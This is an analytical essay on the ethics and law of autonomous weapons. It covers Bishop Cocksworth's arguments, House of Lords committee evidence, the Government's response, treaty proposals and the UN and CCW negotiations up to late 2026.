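A missile approaching a warship at 600 miles an hour covers a mile every six seconds. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that the ship's Phalanx gun, set to automatic, will probably identify a metal object moving at that speed correctly. Houghton said the captain made the decision by choosing automatic mode and is responsible for it. Taddeo more or less agreed, since there is little at sea that the system is likely to misidentify. Nolan, who supports the campaign against killer robots, did not want anyone to give up missile defences, whose crews are on the spot and "can look out the window".

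Phalanx also fires at aircraft, and Hamilton reminded the witnesses that an attacking aircraft has a person in it. So even this case involves killing a person, though one who is attacking the ship at that moment.

A machine in a city street could have the same degree of autonomy. Once a soldier switched it on, it would select and shoot people who matched a description. Ramchurn said that a system might classify a child with a toy gun as a terrorist if someone had tampered with its training data. Attlee described enemy armoured vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, while their crews sat around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read in an intelligence summary that the enemy's forces were losing cohesion would realise that this unit had given up, but a drone might detect only tanks.

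Somebody could write rules for toy guns and campfires in advance, but a street would need a great many such rules, and what the campfires meant depended on a report that the drone might never have received. Proportionality is even harder to write rules for. Nolan pointed out that the military value of an attack depends on the wider strategy, so judging it takes knowledge that the commander has and the weapon lacks. A commander could set a value beforehand, but it might be out of date by the time the weapon fired.

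Houghton was not proposing to field this machine. He told the witnesses on 29 June, "I am not an idiot", and said that he recognised the difference between a ship and a built-up area. He thought that better technology might gradually widen the conditions in which delegation is safe. Defence-in-Depth's *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019) had already warned that autonomy would creep in through defensive systems, where a human operator is too slow, whatever governments' stated policy. It also noted that nobody has a firm definition of a defensive weapon.

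On the ship, prior control would probably satisfy Cocksworth's demand for judgment. The captain can assess the whole situation, including any friendly or civilian aircraft nearby, before switching the gun to automatic, and can switch it off again. In the street, someone would still be answerable for each death, but nobody would have judged that this particular person should die. Cocksworth values the freedom to depart from what one is "programmed to do", which a machine following earlier instructions lacks. He does not discuss prior control in the essay, so this is an inference. Van Diggelen's own test leads to the same conclusion. He told Cocksworth's hearing that a machine should not make moral decisions that people have not planned for, and in a street it would constantly face such decisions.

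Houghton had suggested that machines might eventually make judgments of distinction and proportionality by themselves, while a commander remained legally responsible. Christian Enemark called this "philosophical nonsense, arguably", saying that only humans can make such judgments. On 29 June, Cocksworth came close to the central disagreement when he asked whether it was "a priori simply impossible on philosophical grounds" for machines to make them. The chair turned to Nolan, who had been waiting to speak, and she talked about human supervisors instead. Cocksworth's question was a good one, because Houghton's policy of careful testing might be enough if these judgments are only difficult for machines, but no number of successful trials would help if they are impossible.

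### What the Government promised

The committee recommended that the Government "should ensure human control at all stages of an AWS's lifecycle", as quoted by Drone Wars UK. Cocksworth quotes the same sentence in The Living Church, where "lifecycle" is misprinted as "lifestyle". The committee also wanted meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys, so that it would be clear who was accountable. Houghton agreed, and told the Lords in 2024 that the need to preserve "the pre-eminence of human agency" was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

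The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) accepts most of this. The ministry committed to "meaningful human control", which it said it would achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement", and agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. It listed controls that apply before a weapon is used (such as testing and training), during its use (such as targeting procedures and limits on what the system may do) and afterwards (such as investigations). It also accepted that a fight at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment", which is close to what Houghton and Taddeo had said.

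It is less clear how much this rules out. James Cartlidge, the defence procurement minister, had told the committee on 7 September 2023 that Phalanx is not fully autonomous because someone has to switch it on. He reasoned similarly about anti-tank mines, which nobody controls once they are in the ground but which people designed for a specific purpose. Lord Fairfax then asked about a defensive drone swarm that makes all its own decisions once a person releases it. Lincoln again pointed to the limits people set when they design the system.

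But every weapon has a designer, and somebody nearly always switches it on. By that standard almost no weapon would be fully autonomous, and Britain's promise not to have such weapons would rule out very little. Enemark, in *Written Evidence*, had already warned the committee that a system could fall short of full autonomy and still leave people with too little control. The ministry's distinction between sea and city is more useful than its distinction between "fully" autonomous weapons and the rest, because a commander can at least use it to judge where to be more careful.

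### Who checks

Cocksworth kept returning to the question of whether good principles change what the armed forces do. The Ministry of Defence has an AI ethics advisory panel, which began work in March 2021, and Taddeo was a member. On 27 April, Cocksworth asked her what power the panel had and whether she saw any sign that it affected policy and practice.

Taddeo, who disclosed that the ministry's research laboratory paid for part of her work, said that officials took the panel's comments seriously. But the panel commented on drafts, and her comments were often about wording. The panel had not discussed autonomous weapons and had no role in applying the principles. She wanted a separate board "with a stick" that could review or veto operations.

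In September Cocksworth asked the minister, Cartlidge, how the ministry put its principles into practice. Cartlidge talked about Ukrainian civilians training on Salisbury Plain and the ethical duty to help them defend themselves. When Cocksworth asked again, Lincoln said a forthcoming internal policy document would require developers to analyse hazards and build the principles into their systems. Cocksworth asked whether the ethics panel, or a body like it, could help to check that this was happening. "I am sure we can reflect on that, Lord Bishop", Lincoln replied. By then the panel had met five times in two and a half years. Cartlidge said later in the hearing that one of its members was a former RAF chaplain.

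The committee recommended a larger role for the panel, and Lord Lisvane told the Lords in April 2024 that the Government was reviewing the matter. The panel still existed in March 2025, when the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) introduced Taddeo as a member in a podcast. A panel that meets about twice a year to comment on drafts cannot tell whether a tired operator is approving targets without looking at them. Somebody would have to examine the operators' records and have the authority to stop the system if the operators almost never rejected a target.

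## Whether new international law is needed

Cocksworth has asked whether the law on autonomous weapons is adequate, but he does not appear to have answered publicly. In The Living Church he defends human control as a principle but does not propose a treaty, and he seems to have made no later or fuller statement on the law.

Cocksworth's longest exchange on the subject was with Richard Moyes, at the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June 2023. He asked whether Moyes thought international humanitarian law was "sufficient as it is with a layer of interpretation". Moyes said yes, but then said that it needed "additional legal augmentation". Cocksworth quoted a Ministry of Defence statement that "a conscious, accountable human actor" was still needed to make sure that decisions met the law's requirements. He supposed that Moyes would find this somewhat reassuring but not convincing,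 because the ministry reveals so little. Moyes replied that he did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials". He differed from them mainly in wanting an international rule.

The Government and one of its main critics agree about much of what commanders should do, but disagree about whether states should write it into a treaty.

### Interpreting the law we have

In 2022 Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked ministers about rules to secure meaningful human control over the use of force. Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, replied that Britain did not support new binding rules because IHL was already a "robust, principle-based framework" for all weapons (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons*, 2022). She added that, since states had not agreed what an autonomous weapon was, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems" and might stop legitimate research.

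There are good reasons to rely on existing law. Distinction and proportionality already apply to every weapon, including those nobody had thought of when states wrote the rules. An officer who releases a weapon into a village without any idea what it will hit is already breaking the law. Diplomats might also spend ten years on a treaty and end up describing technology that armies no longer use.

The Government also relies on Article 36 reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Ministry witnesses had described these reviews as a guardrail, but Lord Browne was less impressed. He said that about 174 countries had signed up to the article but only eight seemed to carry out the reviews. Britain was one of the eight, but published nothing that would let an outsider judge how well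 it did them.

Noel Sharkey, who put the number of capable countries at about 12, supports the reviews but thinks they are almost impossible to do properly for an autonomous weapon. Reviewers can measure the energy of a new missile, but they have no formal method for predicting how an autonomous system will behave on a battlefield, especially against other machines.

Moyes raised the more basic problem that reviewers compare weapons with existing law, which has no standard for how well users must understand a weapon or how tightly they must limit where and when it operates. Better testing would not supply one, and because each country does its reviews alone and often in secret, no common standard develops. The Government could partly meet this objection without a treaty by publishing the tests it applies, but even a careful British review does not restrict the weapons other countries build.

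### What a treaty would contain

Moyes's proposal has three parts:

- A ban on systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control. Examples would be a weapon that keeps learning what counts as a target after someone has activated it, or one that nobody can confine to a particular area and period.
- A ban on autonomous systems that target people.
- Rules on the use of everything else. Users would have to understand what will make the weapon apply force, and be able to limit how long and over what area it operates.

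Missile defences like Phalanx would remain legal under these rules. Moyes was not sure that any existing weapon clearly belonged in the first group, though he put the HAROP, an Israeli munition that can circle for a long time looking for targets, near the boundary. For the second group, he cited sentry guns on the Korean border, which could target people autonomously but were not operating in that mode.

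This partly answers Goldie. Moyes's rules describe what a person must be able to do, so a new kind of AI would not make them obsolete, and states would not have to distinguish "fully" autonomous weapons from others. States would interpret words like "sufficiently" differently, but "excessive" in the proportionality rule is no more precise, and armies have worked with it for decades.

The ban on targeting people is harder to defend. Lord Hamilton asked whether Moyes would still forbid a system that killed invading troops at the Korean border if the North Koreans had an identical one. Moyes thought he would, accepting that such a weapon had military uses but noting that anti-personnel mines did too, and that states had banned them after rejecting the argument that smarter mines would be acceptable. He also thought it dangerous to let software sort combatants from civilians, because whether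 someone is a lawful target depends on the circumstances and not on how they look. Even a person carrying a gun is not always a lawful target. He said that the American drone programme had sometimes counted men near a strike as military casualties because of their age, and feared that developers could build a similar prejudice into a target profile.

Moyes's answer to Hamilton would mean South Korean soldiers accepting more danger for the sake of a norm that their enemy might ignore. South Korea has never joined the landmine treaty, largely because of its border with North Korea, and it would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

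### Rivals who will not join

Hamilton thought new rules were hopeless. He told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, at the hearing Cocksworth chaired on 25 May, that the Russians would not even discuss them. He said states had signed up to existing IHL only because it was "largely meaningless", since they knew almost nobody would ever be convicted of a war crime.

Gopal Ramchurn was also doubtful. He said that rules need policing, and that potentially anyone can now build an AI weapon. Jurriaan van Diggelen believes in regulation, but he gave some of the best evidence against it. Inspectors would find software very difficult to audit, and an autonomous attack, unlike a chemical one, leaves no residue to show how it was done. In the Korean sentry guns, for example, the gun, camera and computer could all be the same whether or not a soldier approves each shot, so an inspector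 who examined one would learn little about how its owners later used it.

The Government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review takes a similar view of Britain's competitors. It calls them "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", as quoted by UNA-UK, which campaigns in Britain for the United Nations.

Mariarosaria Taddeo had told the committee, in reply to this kind of argument, that a law does not become void when people break it. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer Hamilton's worry that Britain would obey the law and its enemies would not.

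A better reply is that much of IHL already works without inspectors. Nobody can examine an army in advance and establish that it will not shoot its prisoners. Investigators gather evidence afterwards, and Ramchurn himself suggested that AI systems could record their data in ways that would help prove guilt. The difficulty of inspection is therefore a stronger objection to a ban on possessing a type of weapon than to rules on how commanders use it. It is still a problem for those rules, because the army under investigation would usually hold the records.

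Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who wants much the same treaty as Moyes, cited the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Governments that wanted those bans negotiated them outside the usual consensus bodies and without the United States, Russia or China. Britain joined both. The landmine treaty in particular made landmines disreputable, and for many years even countries outside it used fewer of them.

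But the precedent looks less encouraging than it did in 2023. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, the United States has supplied Ukraine with both kinds of weapon, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty worked best for countries that did not expect to be invaded. Autonomous drones are probably also more useful to an army than mines, so governments would find them harder to give up. A treaty without the major powers could still restrain many countries and discourage exports, but it would probably not stop Russia and Ukraine from using autonomous weapons against each other.

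### What Cocksworth's premises support

Cocksworth's argument about duty does not depend on how well machines perform, so it fits awkwardly with existing law. The rules of distinction and proportionality mainly concern whom an attack harms, and on one reading a sufficiently accurate machine could satisfy both without any human judgment. Sharkey explained that the text leaves room for this because its drafters in 1977 took human control for granted and never stated it as a requirement.

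Cocksworth therefore needs the law to require human judgment for its own sake. The ministry's reading of the law, which requires a "conscious, accountable human actor", would be enough if every state shared it. But other governments can reject this British interpretation, and a later British government could drop it. His premises support an explicit rule, and Moyes's rules on use come closest to the one he needs. His premises do not require a treaty, because a state could bind itself to the rule by statute or published policy.

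The premises do not support Hamilton. If handing a machine the decision to kill is wrong, it is wrong whatever Russia does. That gives Britain a reason to restrain itself, but it does not show that a treaty would restrain anyone else.

Cocksworth evidently thinks a treaty can be worthwhile even if the states it is aimed at do not join. While he was Bishop of Coventry, he wrote *The UK should be leading the way on nuclear disarmament* for the Christian Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In it he supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, and hoped to find common ground between it and the older non-proliferation treaty. He has not said the same about autonomous weapons, and he might see nuclear weapons as a special case because of the scale of destruction they can cause.

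A duty not to hand over lethal judgment would not necessarily mean banning weapons that target people. Suppose a commander sees fifty enemy soldiers crossing open ground, knows that there are no civilians within miles, and switches on a sentry gun for ten minutes. The commander has judged the situation and will answer for the deaths. This seems to hand over the decision to kill no more than ordering an artillery barrage does. Rules on time, area and understanding would allow this use of the gun, but Moyes's ban would prohibit it.

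But soldiers, unlike incoming missiles, can surrender or fall wounded in those ten minutes, and the law already protects them when they do. A gun that kept firing at people with their hands up would break the law and remove the chance of mercy that Cocksworth cares about. A commander who was watching could switch the gun off, so the duty seems to require close supervision of weapons that target people. It would lead to a complete ban only if such supervision were impossible in practice. The evidence on bored and hurried operators makes that plausible but does not prove it.

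A ban on targeting people would also miss some of what Cocksworth objects to. A drone that hunts tanks targets a vehicle but kills the three or four people inside. If a person must judge whether to take a life, that applies to a tank's crew as much as to someone on foot. His principle is therefore broader than Moyes's ban because it covers attacks on tanks, though it is also less strict and might permit the sentry gun.

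Moyes seems to recognise that the ban needs a separate argument. He told Cocksworth that the ban was on "a slightly different footing" from the rest of his proposal, and that it was more a precaution on behalf of society than an interpretation of the law.

Other Christians have gone further than Cocksworth. Croft has called for a UN treaty. JPIT, a joint campaigning team of several British churches, wants one that bans autonomous weapons that target humans. So does the Jesuit Eberechukwu Owuamanam, who writes from experience of humanitarian work in the Global South. In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), Owuamanam argues that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it. This argument is about justice for the victims, whereas Cocksworth writes mostly about the person who gives up the decision, and it makes a stronger case for the ban. Belief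 in the image of God is compatible with either supporting a treaty or not, so there is no good reason to attribute Croft's position to Cocksworth.

### Nuclear command

The committee recommended, in the words of Church Times, "a complete ban on AI use in nuclear command and control". The Government did not accept a ban that broad. It relied on its existing promise that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, however it used AI in the systems around them.

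The Government's promise and the committee's ban are different commitments. If an AI system reported an incoming attack and the prime minister had a few minutes to respond, the prime minister would still make the decision, so the Government would have kept its promise. But the decision would rest on an AI assessment that nobody had time to check. The committee's ban would exclude that system. It might also exclude harmless uses, such as software that spots a failing radio link, so a narrower ban on AI in attack warnings and launch decisions would be easier to defend.

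On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Britain voted against it, although it says it already keeps such control.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Lords committee wanted the Government to help states reach an effective instrument more quickly, but did not choose between a treaty and a non-binding agreement. The Government replied that it was already active in the CCW and still thought existing law sufficient.

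In November 2023, CCW members told their expert group to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) points out that this was not a mandate to negotiate. By September 2025, 42 states thought the draft elements were ready for negotiation. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain, whose absence Moyes (2025) complained about in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Support for negotiating therefore comes from governments that take defence seriously as well as from campaigners.

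The General Assembly has meanwhile voted on the subject every year. Its resolutions do not bind anyone, but no single country can veto them:

| Year | Committee stage (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | |

The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the 2024 vote comes from Human Rights Watch. For 2025, the committee vote comes from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the final vote comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The latest count is in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In June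 2023, Moyes told the Lords that the first of these resolutions would be a test of British leadership. Britain voted for it, but this was not a difficult test, because the resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views.

On 5 September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and said the text was not yet public. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The text is not binding, so international law still does not define these weapons, but Goldie's complaint that a treaty would have to ban undefined systems is weaker than it was in 2022.

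The CCW's review conference followed in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, but their proposal failed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably.

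Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more pessimistic. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), he said that the word "negotiate" was no longer in the final text and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". States could therefore meet for two more years and produce a declaration that forbids nothing. Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's speaking rights, so the conference never formally adopted an agenda.

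The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has missed his target for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2023 he and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude one by 2026, Computer Weekly reported. ABC News describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations, but those have not started either.

Hamilton has been right about Russia so far. His prediction is a reason to doubt that the CCW will produce binding rules, but less of a reason to doubt that other states could agree on some. Rauf thinks the states that most want a treaty are increasingly ready to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did over cluster munitions, if the next two years of talks fail.

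Britain's position has changed little. On 5 June 2026 the Archbishop of Canterbury opened a debate on AI and society in the House of Lords (2026). Like Cocksworth, she began from the belief that God made people in his image, but she mentioned warfare only briefly. Langford (2026) reports that the Conservative peer Baroness Helic then asked whether ministers would keep meaningful human control over killing, and whether they backed international attempts to restrict or ban fully autonomous weapons. Helic said that the people who wrote existing law had assumed that humans would exercise judgment and restraint. Sharkey had made the same point three years earlier. Langford's report includes no answer from the minister. The Government had already committed itself to human control in 2024, so her question about international rules was the more important one. If other states take the talks out of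 the CCW, Britain will have to decide whether to join them or stay in a forum where Russia has a veto.
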